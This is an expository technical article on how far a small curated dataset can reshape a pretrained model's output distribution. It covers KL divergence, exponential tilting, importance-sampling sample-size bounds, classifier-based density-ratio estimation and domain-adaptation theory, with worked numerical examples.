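# How Far a Small Curated Dataset Can Reshape a Pretrained Model's Output Distribution

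## What it means to reshape an output distribution

A generative model produces text, images, molecules or other data by drawing at random from a probability distribution that it has learned from examples. Its output distribution is the set of probabilities it gives to everything it might produce, for one prompt or over a set of prompts. Developers first pretrain a base model on a very large and mixed body of data. They then fine-tune it on a much smaller body of data to make some outputs more common and others rarer, for example to get helpful answers instead of rambling ones, or antibiotics instead of arbitrary molecules. Researchers use both theory and experiments to study how far a few dozen to a few thousand chosen examples can move the output distribution, and whether the change lasts.

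### How a model defines a distribution

Language models work with tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of some tens of thousands. Given a prompt and the text so far, the network computes one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. A sampler draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again, until it draws a special token that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer $x$ to a prompt $z$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

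$$p(x \mid z) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid z, x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

This distribution is too large to write down as a list. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, there are roughly $10^{470}$ possible texts of a hundred tokens (Aboulalaâ, 2026, *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*). The network computes only the next-token probabilities along the text at hand. Because those probabilities multiply, small changes compound. If training raises the probability of every token in a hundred-token answer by 5%, the whole answer becomes about 130 times as likely.

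Two common sampling settings change the output distribution without changing the model's weights. Temperature divides the scores before the softmax, and a value below 1 favours tokens that were already likely. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities reach a threshold, such as 0.95, when added together, and discards the rest. A comparison of a model before and after fine-tuning has to hold both settings fixed so that their effects aren't mistaken for those of training.

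Training a diffusion model, the kind that generates many of today's images, adds random noise to real images in many small steps, perhaps a thousand, and teaches a network to undo one step at a time. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and uses the network to remove it step by step. This too defines a distribution over images, but the probability of any one image is hard to compute because many different paths lead from noise to the same image. Diamant and Trippe (2026), in *Calibrating Generative Models to Feature Distributions with MMD Finetuning*, work instead with the log-probability of one whole path, which is a sum over its steps.

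### Density ratio, KL divergence and support

Suppose a base model asked for a short poem writes a haiku 10% of the time, and after fine-tuning it does so 50% of the time. The density ratio of an output is its probability under the target distribution (here, the fine-tuned model's) divided by its probability under the base model. The ratio is 0.5/0.1 = 5 for haiku and 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 for everything else. We can compute this ratio directly if we have both models, but estimating it from samples alone requires special methods.

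The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, averages the logarithm of this ratio over the outputs of the first distribution:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

For the haiku model, KL(new‖base) is 0.5 ln 5 + 0.5 ln 0.56, or about 0.51 nats (0.74 bits). The divergence is zero only if the two distributions agree everywhere. It is not an ordinary distance, because the order matters; KL(base‖new) is 0.37 nats. The divergence would be larger if haiku had been rarer under the base model. If the base model had written a haiku only once in a thousand poems, the same rise to 50% would give 2.76 nats.

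The support of a distribution is the set of outputs to which it gives non-zero probability. If $P$ gives non-zero probability to anything outside the support of $Q$, KL($P$‖$Q$) is infinite. This definition is nearly useless for language models, because the softmax never returns exactly zero and every permitted text is therefore in the support of every model. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) instead use a practical definition of support, based on which outputs appear in a fixed number of samples. An output with probability $s$ appears at least once in $n$ independent samples with probability $1-(1-s)^n$. For example, a verse form that the model writes once in a million poems has about a 0.1% chance of appearing among a thousand. A claim that a model never produced some output therefore means that the output didn't appear within some number of samples, and it is hard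 to interpret unless that number is given.

### Types of fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on prompts paired with good answers, adjusting the weights to make those answers more probable. The loss is the average of −log p(answer | prompt) over the training set. Minimising it is the same as minimising KL(data‖model), as Aboulalaâ derives for training in general. KL in this direction heavily penalises giving almost no probability to an answer in the set, and it has no term for prompts outside the set. Behaviour on those prompts can still change, because the same weights produce every answer.

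Reinforcement learning needs a score where supervised fine-tuning needs answers. The model writes its own attempts, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Developers often subtract a penalty for straying from the base model, so that training maximises the average reward minus β·KL(new‖base). The best possible solution has a closed form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

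This is a tilted distribution, in which each base probability is multiplied by an exponential weight and the results are rescaled to sum to one. An output with zero base probability stays at zero whatever its reward. A small β, meaning a weak penalty, permits large movements. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a weak penalty pushes a model that cannot represent the ideal solution towards a few correct outputs at the expense of the others. Developers commonly use both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), for instance, describes applying them in that order to each specialist model, then training a single model to imitate the specialists.

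Either kind of training can update all the weights or only a small add-on. The most popular add-on is the low-rank adapter, or LoRA, which freezes each weight matrix $W$ and learns a correction, $W' = W + \gamma BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices with few entries and $\gamma$ is a fixed scale. The smallest such adapter for a model with 8 billion parameters has about 3 million parameters. In Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, well-configured adapters matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized supervised datasets. They fell behind when the data exceeded their capacity, when they covered only the attention layers, and, in some settings, when training used large batches, even on a dataset of just 10,000 examples. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structure even when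 they perform equally well.

### Three kinds of change

Fine-tuning can make some of the model's existing outputs more common, reduce the variety of its outputs, or add outputs it never produced before. The table shows each change in the poem-writing model, using invented numbers. In this example, the base model writes a limerick once in a million poems.

| | Base model | Haiku raised | Variety narrowed | Limericks added |
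|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free verse | 70% | 39% | 97% | 56% |
| Sonnet | 20% | 11% | 2% | 16% |
| Haiku | 10% | 50% | 1% | 8% |
| Limerick | ~0% | ~0% | ~0% | 20% |
| KL(new‖base), nats | 0 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 2.26 |
| KL(base‖new), nats | 0 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.22 |

In the haiku column, free verse and sonnets keep their old proportion of seven to two. Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025) show in *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints* that, of all the distributions that give a class of outputs a required share, the one closest to the base model in KL divergence is again a tilted base distribution. Here the tilt multiplies the probability of every haiku by one constant and that of everything else by another, so proportions within each group stay the same. Wu and colleagues found a real case of a raised share when they compared models before and after reinforcement learning on problems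 with checkable answers. On a hard graph-colouring task, training raised success on the first attempt from 12% to 96%, but both models reached 100% when given 2,048 attempts per question. The superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that models learn nearly all they know in pretraining and that later training mostly brings it out, in effect predicts that most fine-tuning likewise raises the share of outputs the model could already produce.

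Narrowing, which *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) calls "sharpening", is easier to miss. Likely outputs become more likely and unlikely ones less so. In the table, KL(new‖base) barely reflects this change because it averages over the new model's outputs, which are almost all free verse. KL(base‖new) averages over the base model's outputs, so it does reflect the missing sonnets and haiku. *ARMOR* (2026) tracked both directions during reinforcement learning and found that a stronger penalty reduced KL(new‖base) drastically, while KL(base‖new) fell much more slowly. Reporting only KL(new‖base), the direction that training usually penalises, can therefore hide a loss of variety.

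Additions raise KL(new‖base) the most, and the increase grows with the logarithm of the rarity. They also seem to be the least common result of reinforcement learning. One model in the comparison by Wu and colleagues solved 48 questions that its base model had never solved within the sampling budget, but lost 175 that the base model could solve, out of about 3,400. The method may explain much of that imbalance, since reinforcement learning trains on the model's own attempts, whereas supervised fine-tuning adds outside text. When the same group trained one base model both ways on the same mathematics dataset, the supervised version kept or widened its coverage on all six benchmarks, while the reinforcement-learning version lost coverage on four. However, the dataset held about 103,000 problems, far more than a small curated set.

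### Equal averages, different distributions

Most evaluations report an average score, which can hide any of these changes. For example, if model A solves each of ten problems on half of its attempts, and model B solves five of them every time and the other five never, both score 50%. With ten attempts per problem, A will almost certainly solve all ten at least once (the chance of missing any given problem is $0.5^{10}$, about 0.1%), while B will still solve five.

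Training can push a model's success rate on individual problems towards always or never. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked a small language model's success rate on each problem in a training set of school mathematics questions. Under two standard reinforcement-learning methods, the rates moved towards 0 or 1, leaving few in between. Coverage, the number of problems a model can solve, can also stay the same while the problems it solves change. On one language benchmark, Wu and colleagues found that a model solved 12 questions before training and 12 after, but only ten questions were in both sets.

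Two models can both perform a task perfectly and still have different output distributions. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, had a network sort handwritten digits into even and odd, and accepted any even digit as a correct label for an even image. On even images, a network that always answers "4" and one that spreads its answers over 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are both perfectly accurate, but their output distributions are far apart. Training objectives can also fail to separate such distributions, since, as Diamant and Trippe point out, a method that matches only the average of some feature cannot tell apart two distributions with the same average.

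### What "small" and "curated" mean

*DeepSeek-V4* reports pretraining two versions of its model on 32 and 33 trillion tokens, and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives about 12 trillion for a model that also inherited weights from its predecessor. A curated set of 1,000 examples of 500 tokens each holds half a million tokens, or one for every 66 million in the larger DeepSeek run. Outside language, the gap can be much narrower. Diamant and Trippe adapted a molecule generator with 174 known antibiotics after pretraining on 1.3 million drug-like molecules, or about one antibiotic for every 7,500 pretraining molecules. "Small" therefore describes the curated set's size relative to the pretraining data, and results from one field do not carry over to another just because both used a few hundred examples.

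A curated dataset consists of examples that someone chose because they show the wanted behaviour. Careful selection can make each example more informative, but it also means that the dataset is seldom a random sample of the target distribution. Its writers have habits, favourite topics and a typical answer length, and the training loss does not distinguish these from the intended behaviour. The examples alone also do not determine which of their features the model should copy.

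It is also hard to judge whether a curated set added something new, because outsiders rarely know what was in the pretraining data. An output that looks new after fine-tuning may have been in the original corpus. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, audited the documentation of 41 releases of models with public weights. The documentation adequately disclosed the size of the pretraining data for 37 releases, but the mix of subject domains for only three.

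### What experiments measure

On-target change is change in the behaviour that the curated set was meant to teach. Experimenters measure it by the share of outputs that show the behaviour, the loss on held-out examples, or the distance between the features of generated and target samples. The measured change depends on the prompts, since a model may change completely on questions that resemble its training examples and hardly at all on others.

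Off-target change is any other change in the model's outputs, such as skills that decline or traits that appear on prompts the curated set did not address. No test can cover all of it, so researchers would like a proxy. Shenfeld and colleagues proposed the KL divergence between the base and fine-tuned models, measured only on the new task. A curve fitted to this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in their digit experiment and 71% in language models. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports more mixed results. Greater divergence was associated with more forgetting on one dataset but often with less on another, although each correlation rested on only six data points. KL divergence on the new task is therefore a useful warning sign but a poor substitute for testing the other tasks directly.

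Persistence is how much of the on-target change remains after further training on other data. Answering questions does not change a model's weights, so the issue arises only with further training. Experimenters repeat the on-target measurement at intervals during that training and record how many steps or examples it takes for the behaviour to fade. They also record whether the behaviour settles at the base model's level or above it.

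## Theory: reweighting the outputs a model already produces

Developers can shift a model's output distribution without training by using importance sampling. They draw many outputs from the base model and weight each one by its density ratio, which is its probability under the target distribution divided by its probability under the base model. Weighted averages over these outputs estimate averages under the target distribution, and outputs picked at random in proportion to their weights are approximate draws from it. Because the method only selects among outputs that the base model already produces, it is a useful baseline for fine-tuning. If selection can reach a target with little compute, a fine-tuned model that reaches the same target may have learned nothing new.

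Take a base model that ends 2% of its answers with a question, and a developer who wants 50%.

### The nearest distribution that meets a requirement

Many distributions meet this requirement, including one in which half of all answers end with the same four words. As in the haiku example, the one closest to the base model in KL divergence is a tilted distribution. The theorem that Smith and colleagues state covers any list of features with required averages, not only the share of one class:

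$$p_\alpha(x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(x)\,\exp(\alpha \cdot h(x))}{Z_\alpha}$$

Here $h(x)$ gives the features of output $x$ as numbers, $\alpha$ holds one tilt per feature, and $Z_\alpha$ rescales the total to one. A short argument shows why nothing else is closer. Let $p$ be any distribution with the required averages. The logarithm of $p_\alpha/p_{\text{base}}$ is $\alpha \cdot h(x) - \ln Z_\alpha$. Its average depends only on the average of $h$, which is the same under $p$ as under $p_\alpha$. It follows that

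$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{\text{base}}) = \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_\alpha) + \mathrm{KL}(p_\alpha \,\|\, p_{\text{base}})$$

The first term on the right is zero only when $p$ is the tilted distribution, so every other choice costs more.

In the example, $h$ is 1 for an answer that ends with a question and 0 otherwise. The odds have to rise from 2:98 to 50:50, a factor of 49, so the tilt is ln 49 ≈ 3.89. After rescaling, each answer that ends with a question has weight 0.5/0.02 = 25, and each of the others has weight 0.5/0.98 ≈ 0.51. The KL divergence of the new distribution from the original is 0.5 ln 25 + 0.5 ln 0.51, or about 1.27 nats.

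Uneven weights reduce the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted samples that a weighted sample is worth. It is usually computed as $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$. About 20 of a thousand base answers end with a question, and if weighting gives those 20 half of the total weight, the effective sample size falls to about 78. The table shows how the effective sample size changes with the required share.

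| Required share of answers ending with a question | 10% | 50% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt | 1.69 | 3.89 | 6.09 | infinite |
| Weight of an answer with a question | 5 | 25 | 45 | 50 |
| Weight of any other answer | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0 |
| KL(target‖base), nats | 0.08 | 1.27 | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| What 1,000 base samples are worth | 754 | 78 | 25 | 20 |

The theorem requires the target averages to lie strictly inside the range that distributions over the base model's possible outputs can attain. No finite tilt can make 100% of answers end with a question, because 100% is on the edge of that range, although discarding all the answers that don't end with one would. If the base model never ended an answer with a question, no weights could produce even 1%. Requirements can also conflict. If every answer that ends with a question also opens with a greeting, no reweighting can make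 50% of answers end with a question and only 20% open with a greeting.

The drawn samples narrow the range further. With 100 base answers, there is a 13% chance that none ends with a question, in which case no tilt exists for that sample. The problem grows quickly with the number of features. Smith and colleagues simulated a model with many independent yes-or-no features, each at 50%, and tried to estimate the tilts that would bring them all to 80%. With 100,000 base samples, there was usually no solution beyond about 30 features. In an application to protein structures, they had to cut the number of requirements from 99 to 15 before 2,500 samples were enough. One of their two fine-tuning methods depends on estimating these tilts.

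### Learning the density ratio from examples

A developer with a curated set often can't name the features that matter, and so can't write down $h$. A classifier can estimate the density ratio directly from the two collections of outputs. Mix $n_c$ curated items with $n_b$ samples from the base model, and train a classifier to output the probability $d(x)$ that item $x$ came from the curated set. With the usual logarithmic loss, the best possible classifier returns the true proportion of curated items among all items like $x$:

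$$d(x) = \frac{n_c\, p_{\text{target}}(x)}{n_c\, p_{\text{target}}(x) + n_b\, p_{\text{base}}(x)}$$

Dividing $d$ by $1-d$ cancels the denominator and leaves the density ratio, up to the relative size of the two sets:

$$\frac{p_{\text{target}}(x)}{p_{\text{base}}(x)} = \frac{n_b}{n_c} \cdot \frac{d(x)}{1-d(x)}$$

If the sets are equal in size, the ratio is $d/(1-d)$. Suppose instead that the developer has 100 curated answers, 50 of them ending with a question, and 1,000 base answers, 20 of them ending with one. Of the 70 answers that end with a question, 50 are curated, so $d$ = 0.714 and $d/(1-d)$ = 2.5. Multiplying by 1,000/100 gives the correct weight of 25. The same steps give 0.51 for the other answers. Without the correction, every weight is ten times too small, but this doesn't matter if the developer then divides each weight by the sum of the weights.

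*Bias Correction of Learned Generative Models using Likelihood-Free Importance Weighting* (Grover, Song and colleagues, 2019) applies this method to generative models that match their training data imperfectly. The researchers trained a classifier to tell real data from a model's samples, then used it to weight the samples. They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares features of generated and real images and is lower when they match more closely. Weighting reduced the FID from 58.7 to 55.8 for the generator PixelCNN++ and from 20.4 to 17.3 for SNGAN. Two separate sets of real photographs scored 5.2 against each other, so most of the gap remained. The researchers give two possible explanations for such a gap: the classifier is imperfect, or the generator gives no probability to part of the real data, which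 weighting cannot fix.

The weights were more useful for choosing among generated training examples. Omniglot contains more than 1,600 kinds of handwritten character, with only 20 examples of each. A character classifier trained on the real examples reached 66.03% accuracy. Adding generated characters with equal weight gave 66.00%, and adding them with estimated weights gave 68.18%. Some good images still received low weights. Grover and colleagues suspect that small artefacts, such as a blurry speck, marked these images as generated without making them worse examples of their characters.

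Choi, Grover and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision*, applied the weights during training. They had a large set of celebrity photographs, 90% of them labelled female, and a smaller set balanced between the sexes. They trained an image generator from scratch on both sets, multiplying the loss on each photograph from the large set by its estimated density ratio. On average, this cut the imbalance in the generated faces by 49.3% compared with equal weights. The reduction was 23.9% when the large set was 80% female, and 32.5% when both sex and hair colour were out of balance. A generator trained only on the balanced set produced nothing recognisable, so the large set was necessary despite its imbalance. The balanced sets ranged from a tenth of the large set's size to its full size, so even the smallest contained thousands of images.

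Choi and colleagues had built the imbalance themselves, so they could calculate the loss of the best possible classifier and compare it with the loss of theirs. With sets of equal size, the best possible loss was 0.591 and their classifier's was 0.605, while guessing would give 0.693. Even the best possible classifier is right only 70% of the time here, because both sets contain women and men.

### How many base samples reweighting needs

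Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, proved that reweighting needs roughly $e^L$ base samples, where $L$ is the KL divergence of the target from the base in nats. $L$ is also the average of $\ln \rho$ over outputs drawn from the target, where $\rho$ is the target's density divided by the base's. If $\ln \rho$ usually stays close to that average, the base model produces outputs typical of the target only about once in $e^L$ draws. With far fewer draws, the weighted sample contains almost nothing typical of the target.

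Their theorem makes "roughly" precise. With $n = e^{L+t}$ samples, the average error in estimating the mean of a function $f$ is at most

$$\|f\| \left( e^{-t/4} + 2\sqrt{\Pr(\ln \rho > L + t/2)} \right)$$

where $\|f\|$ is the root-mean-square size of $f$ under the target and the probability is also under the target. With $n = e^{L-t}$ samples, a matching bound shows that even the total weight, which should average one per sample, probably comes out too low. The threshold is therefore sharp on a logarithmic scale, with a margin set by how much $\ln \rho$ fluctuates.

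Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, derives the lower limit more simply. Any weighting of $N$ samples is at most $\ln N$ nats from equal weighting, reaching that distance only when all the weight is on one sample. A target $L$ nats from the base therefore needs at least about $e^L$ samples. Sanz-Alonso also proposes an effective sample size based on KL divergence, which for 1,000 samples in the question example is 1,000/$e^{1.27}$, or about 280. The usual formula gives 78 because it penalises large weights more heavily.

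The condition on fluctuations matters a great deal for short outputs and single features. By the exp(KL) rule, exp(1.27), or about four base answers, should be enough to raise the share of answers ending in a question from 2% to 50%, but there is a 92% chance that none of the four ends in a question. The rule fails because $\ln \rho$ is either 3.22 or −0.67, never close to its average of 1.27. The error is larger for rarer features. If the base model ended one answer in a million with a question, reaching 50% would require a KL of 6.2 nats and exp(KL) would be about 500, although a developer would need a million draws to expect a single example. For a single rare feature, the base model's rate is a better guide to how many draws are needed.

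Long outputs behave differently because many small contributions average out. KL divergence adds up over tokens:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{P}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \,\|\, Q(x_t \mid x_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

A change of 0.1 nats per token is modest, about enough to turn an even choice between two words into a 72–28 choice. Over 200 tokens it adds up to 20 nats, which requires about exp(20) ≈ 5×10⁸ base samples. If the 200 choices are independent, $\ln \rho$ fluctuates by about 6 nats, so the true requirement could be several hundred times larger or smaller. Doubling the length to 400 tokens squares the estimated number of samples. Chatterjee and Diaconis work through the same pattern with coin tosses, where the logarithm of the sample size grows in proportion to the number of tosses.

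Grover and colleagues saw this effect in simulated robotics. They learned a model of how a robot moves, used it to predict the total reward of a control program over 100 steps, and weighted each simulated run by the product of its 100 step weights. This correction halved the prediction error on average across three robots. For the most complex one, a humanoid learning to stand, it raised the estimate from 8,417 to 9,372, where the true value was 14,170, and increased the standard error from 28 to 375.

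Some useful changes require far fewer samples because they affect few tokens. When Smith and colleagues trained a language model to balance the sex of characters in children's stories, the average change was below 0.01 nats per token. At that rate, the total change over 200 tokens is less than 2 nats. The sample requirement depends on how much of the text has to change, so selection can easily shift the proportions of a few common traits but can't easily produce a new style that affects every sentence.

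It is hard to check from the samples alone whether there are enough of them. A common test is to estimate the variance of the weighted average and stop sampling when the estimate is small. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that, for any chosen tolerance, sampling will probably pass this test by a sample size that does not depend on the distributions. In their example, which reweights 100 tosses of a fair coin to represent a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small from one sample to a million, including at sizes where the actual error was large. They suggest instead tracking the largest single weight's share of the total weight, averaged over repeated draws, and requiring it to fall below a threshold such as 1%. In the question example, that would take about 2,500 base answers.

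This test can fail too, as they acknowledge, because no statistic computed from the weights can reveal outputs that never appeared in the sample. Suppose a million outputs are equally likely under the base, and the target puts half its probability on one of them and spreads the rest evenly over the others. Until that one output is sampled, every weight is identical and the sample looks ideal. In the same way, a hundred base answers with no question among them would get equal weights and an apparent effective sample size of 100.

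### Why training avoids this cost

Reweighting needs 5×10⁸ samples because the base model stays fixed and has to produce a whole answer typical of the target by chance. With 200 even choices, the base model picks the favoured word about 100 times, with a standard deviation of about 7. A typical target answer has it 144 times, more than six standard deviations higher. Once fine-tuning has moved each choice to 72–28, almost every answer has the favoured word about 144 times. Sampling takes no more computation than before, because the sampler still makes the choices one at a time.

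Training also gets more from each example than reweighting, which can only accept or reject whole answers. A curated answer of 200 tokens supplies 200 predictions to learn from, and because they all use the same network weights, an adjustment learned at one position can carry over to others. This advantage depends on the network applying the pattern to prompts outside the curated set, which the theory of importance sampling does not guarantee.

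Reinforcement learning is more limited by what the base model already produces than supervised fine-tuning is, because it has to sample a good answer before it can reward one. Both reweighting and reinforcement learning therefore need many samples to find a behaviour that the base model shows once in a million answers. Reinforcement learning reduces this problem by changing the model during training, so later batches come from a distribution closer to the target. The fine-tuning methods of Smith and colleagues draw each batch from the current model, which makes every importance weight equal to one at the time of the update.

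Sanz-Alonso mentions a related remedy for importance sampling called tempering, which passes through a series of intermediate targets. This can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. Moving the 200 choices from 50–50 to 72–28 in one step means a KL divergence of 20 nats. If the tilt is applied in ten equal increments, the divergence is only about 0.2 nats per step, and a few hundred samples per step would be plenty. But each step needs fresh samples from the distribution reached in the previous one, which a model in training can supply and a fixed base model cannot.

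Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond exponential tilting*, moved the sampler toward rare events to estimate probabilities as small as 5×10⁻²⁰³ in a simulated random process, with 100,000 simulated paths per estimate. Ordinary sampling would never have reached the event. The standard method shifts the average of the random inputs to the most likely way for the event to happen, but its relative error still grows slowly as the event becomes rarer. If the sampler also matches the shape of the region around that point, its relative error shrinks instead. A sampler in the right place therefore still needs more samples if its shape is wrong. The paper's analyses based on variance and on exp(KL) gave the same rates of growth.

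### When curated items are few

The number of base samples limits how well a weighted collection can represent a known target, and drawing more takes only computation. The curated items determine what the target is. If a developer has 50 curated items and half end with a question, the standard error on the target share of outputs that end with a question is about 7 percentage points, and drawing more base samples would not reduce it. The exp(KL) rule applies only to the number of base samples, so it can't be used to decide how many curated items to collect.

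The classifier can also be too accurate. In the question example, with equal numbers of curated and base answers, the ideal classifier is right 74% of the time, because half of the curated answers have no question and look just like base answers. A large network can do better by memorising the curated items or by picking up an irrelevant habit of the person who wrote them. As its accuracy on the training items approaches 100%, $d$ approaches 1 on the curated items and 0 on the base samples. The estimated ratio then goes to infinity on the curated items and to zero on the base samples, including the base answers that end with a question. High accuracy may therefore mean that the classifier no longer estimates the density ratio.

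*Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (Choi, Liao and Ermon, 2021) shows how this happens in a simple case. The two distributions are normal with standard deviation 1, centred at $m$ and $-m$, so the true log-ratio is a straight line of slope $2m$. If all the samples from the first distribution are positive and all those from the second are negative, the classifier can always lower its loss by making the slope steeper, and the fitted slope grows without limit. Only samples on the wrong side of zero prevent this. About one sample in 740 falls there at $m = 3$, and about one in 3.5 million at $m = 5$. The amount of data needed to avoid the problem grows exponentially with $m^2$.

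The same failure occurs with real images. *Training Unbiased Diffusion Models from Biased Dataset* (Kim, Na et al., 2024) applied classifier weights to a set of portraits that was 80% female, using a reference set one-eighth its size. With a balanced reference, the correct weights would be about 0.63 for women and 2.5 for men, but the classifier gave more than 75% of the portraits a weight below 0.01. Training with those weights effectively discarded most of the large set and gave an FID of 5.50, worse than the 4.88 from training on all the images without weights.

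Calibration is the first safeguard. A classifier is calibrated if, among the items it gives a 70% probability of being curated, about 70% are. Choi and colleagues (2020) checked this on held-out images and found most of their classifiers already calibrated. They recommend rescaling the probabilities of any classifier that isn't. They also had to put equal numbers from both sets into every training batch, since otherwise the classifier assigned everything to the larger set. Calibration is necessary but not sufficient. A classifier that gives every item the same probability, equal to the overall proportion of curated items, is perfectly calibrated, but its density ratios all equal one, so reweighting with it changes nothing. With only 50 curated items, few can be held out for the check.

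A developer can also soften the weights. Grover and colleagues describe raising them to a power between 0 and 1, which they call flattening, and setting a minimum weight. Both methods trade accuracy for stability. With a power of one half, the weights of 25 and 0.51 in the question example become 5 and 0.71. A thousand base samples then have an effective sample size of 640 instead of 78, but only 12.5% of the weighted answers end with a question.

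Other methods bring the two distributions closer together before estimating the ratio. Choi, Liao and Ermon train an invertible network on both sets to map every item into a shared feature space, where the samples form a single ball. The true density ratio at each point stays the same because the map is invertible, but it is easier to estimate with a classifier. In their two-dimensional test, this gave much more accurate ratios than a classifier on the raw data. The benefit depended on training the map to model the data. When the map was trained only to help the classifier, the two groups stayed about as far apart as before and the estimates remained poor.

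Kim and colleagues use the noise that diffusion models already add to images. Noise blurs the differences between the two sets, so they overlap more when a classifier compares equally noisy images. Kim and colleagues estimate a separate ratio at each noise level and use it both to weight the loss and to correct the direction in which the model learns to remove noise. On a toy problem, the total estimation error was 39% of the error from using clean data alone. On an unbalanced version of CIFAR-10, with a reference set 5% as large as the biased set, the method reached an FID of 11.51, compared with 15.79 for ordinary weights and 12.99 for no weights. Nearly all of the gain came from the correction, which scored 11.62 alone, while the noise-level weights alone scored 13.27. On the portraits, with a reference set only 1.25% as large as the biased set, the full method scored 7.10, compared with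 7.29 for unweighted training.

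## Theory: what a few target examples are worth beside a large source sample

The pretraining data may partly make up for a shortage of curated items, because much of what it contains also applies to the target distribution. Domain adaptation, a branch of learning theory, studies how far a large sample from one distribution (the source) can substitute for a small sample from another (the target). Most of its theorems concern classifiers, which assign a label to each input, so they don't apply directly to generators.

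### The terms of the adaptation bound

Suppose a company has thousands of book reviews labelled positive or negative and wants to classify reviews of clothing. The task is the same, but the vocabulary differs: "pedestrian" condemns a novel and seldom appears in a review of a shirt. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that every classifier $h$ in a chosen class satisfies

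$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d(S,T) + \lambda$$

plus a small allowance for estimating the distance from samples. Here $\varepsilon_T(h)$ is the error on the target and $\varepsilon_S(h)$ the error on the source. To get the distance $d(S,T)$, take any two classifiers in the class and compare how often they disagree on source inputs with how often they disagree on target inputs. The distance is twice the largest such gap. Finally, $\lambda$ is the lowest total of source error and target error that any single classifier in the class can reach. With a source error of 5%, half the distance at 10% and $\lambda$ at 4%, the target error is at most 19%.

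For the proof, let $h^*$ be the classifier that achieves $\lambda$. On the target, the error rate of $h$ is at most that of $h^*$ plus the rate at which the two disagree. Their disagreement rate on the source differs from that on the target by at most half the distance. On the source, the two can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong.

Ben-David and colleagues approximate their distance between domains by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, much as in density-ratio estimation. If the best such classifier mislabels 45% of each, the estimate is 2(1 − 0.45 − 0.45) = 0.2. This is a lower bound on the distance in the theorem, so the true guarantee may be weaker than the estimate implies. A more familiar distance would compare the probabilities of every possible set of inputs under the two domains, but no finite sample can estimate it reliably, and it includes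 differences that could not affect any classifier in the class.

Estimating $\lambda$ is harder, because it requires labelled target data, and a developer with plenty of that would have little need for the source. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) lists two dozen groups of bounds, most of which contain a term that nobody can estimate. For reviews, $\lambda$ is probably small, since one classifier based on positive and negative words should work for every product. In fine-tuning, $\lambda$ is often large. If a developer wants the answer to every prompt to differ from the source's answer, no single model suits both source and target. With two possible labels and every label reversed, $\lambda$ is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing.

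### When to train on the target alone

If the company also has some labelled clothing reviews, it can minimise a weighted error, giving weight $\alpha$ to the average error on the target sample and $1-\alpha$ to that on the source sample. For this case, Ben-David and colleagues bound how far the result falls short of the best possible target classifier. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is

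$$\sqrt{V\left(\frac{\alpha^2}{m_T} + \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{m_S}\right)} + (1-\alpha)A$$

where $m_T$ and $m_S$ are the numbers of target and source examples and $A$ is half the domain distance plus $\lambda$. $V$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way, and it measures how flexible the class is. The square root is the cost of having finite samples, and $(1-\alpha)A$ is the cost of learning from the wrong domain. More source data reduces only the cost of finite samples.

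With unlimited source data, the bound becomes $\alpha\sqrt{V/m_T} + (1-\alpha)A$, a straight line in $\alpha$, so its minimum is at one end. Once $m_T$ reaches $V/A^2$, the minimum is at $\alpha = 1$, which means using the target sample alone and ignoring even an infinite source sample. With fewer target examples, some source data always helps. Ben-David and colleagues illustrate this with values close to those of their review task, $V$ = 1,601 and $A$ = 0.715, which put the threshold at about 3,130 target reviews. With 1,000 target reviews and a million source reviews, their formula gives the target sample 2.3% of the weight, so each target review counts about 23 times as much as a source review.

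These numbers are not reliable in themselves. At the threshold, the error the bound adds for finite samples is also 0.715, while a classifier that guesses at random between two labels is wrong only half the time. The researchers acknowledge having far too little data for the bound to give meaningful values, so they tested its shape instead. They trained linear classifiers on Amazon reviews with clothing as the target, and varied the source, the sample sizes and $\alpha$. The value of $\alpha$ that minimised an approximate version of the bound also gave low test error in each comparison. More distant sources gave higher errors, and more target data raised the best $\alpha$.

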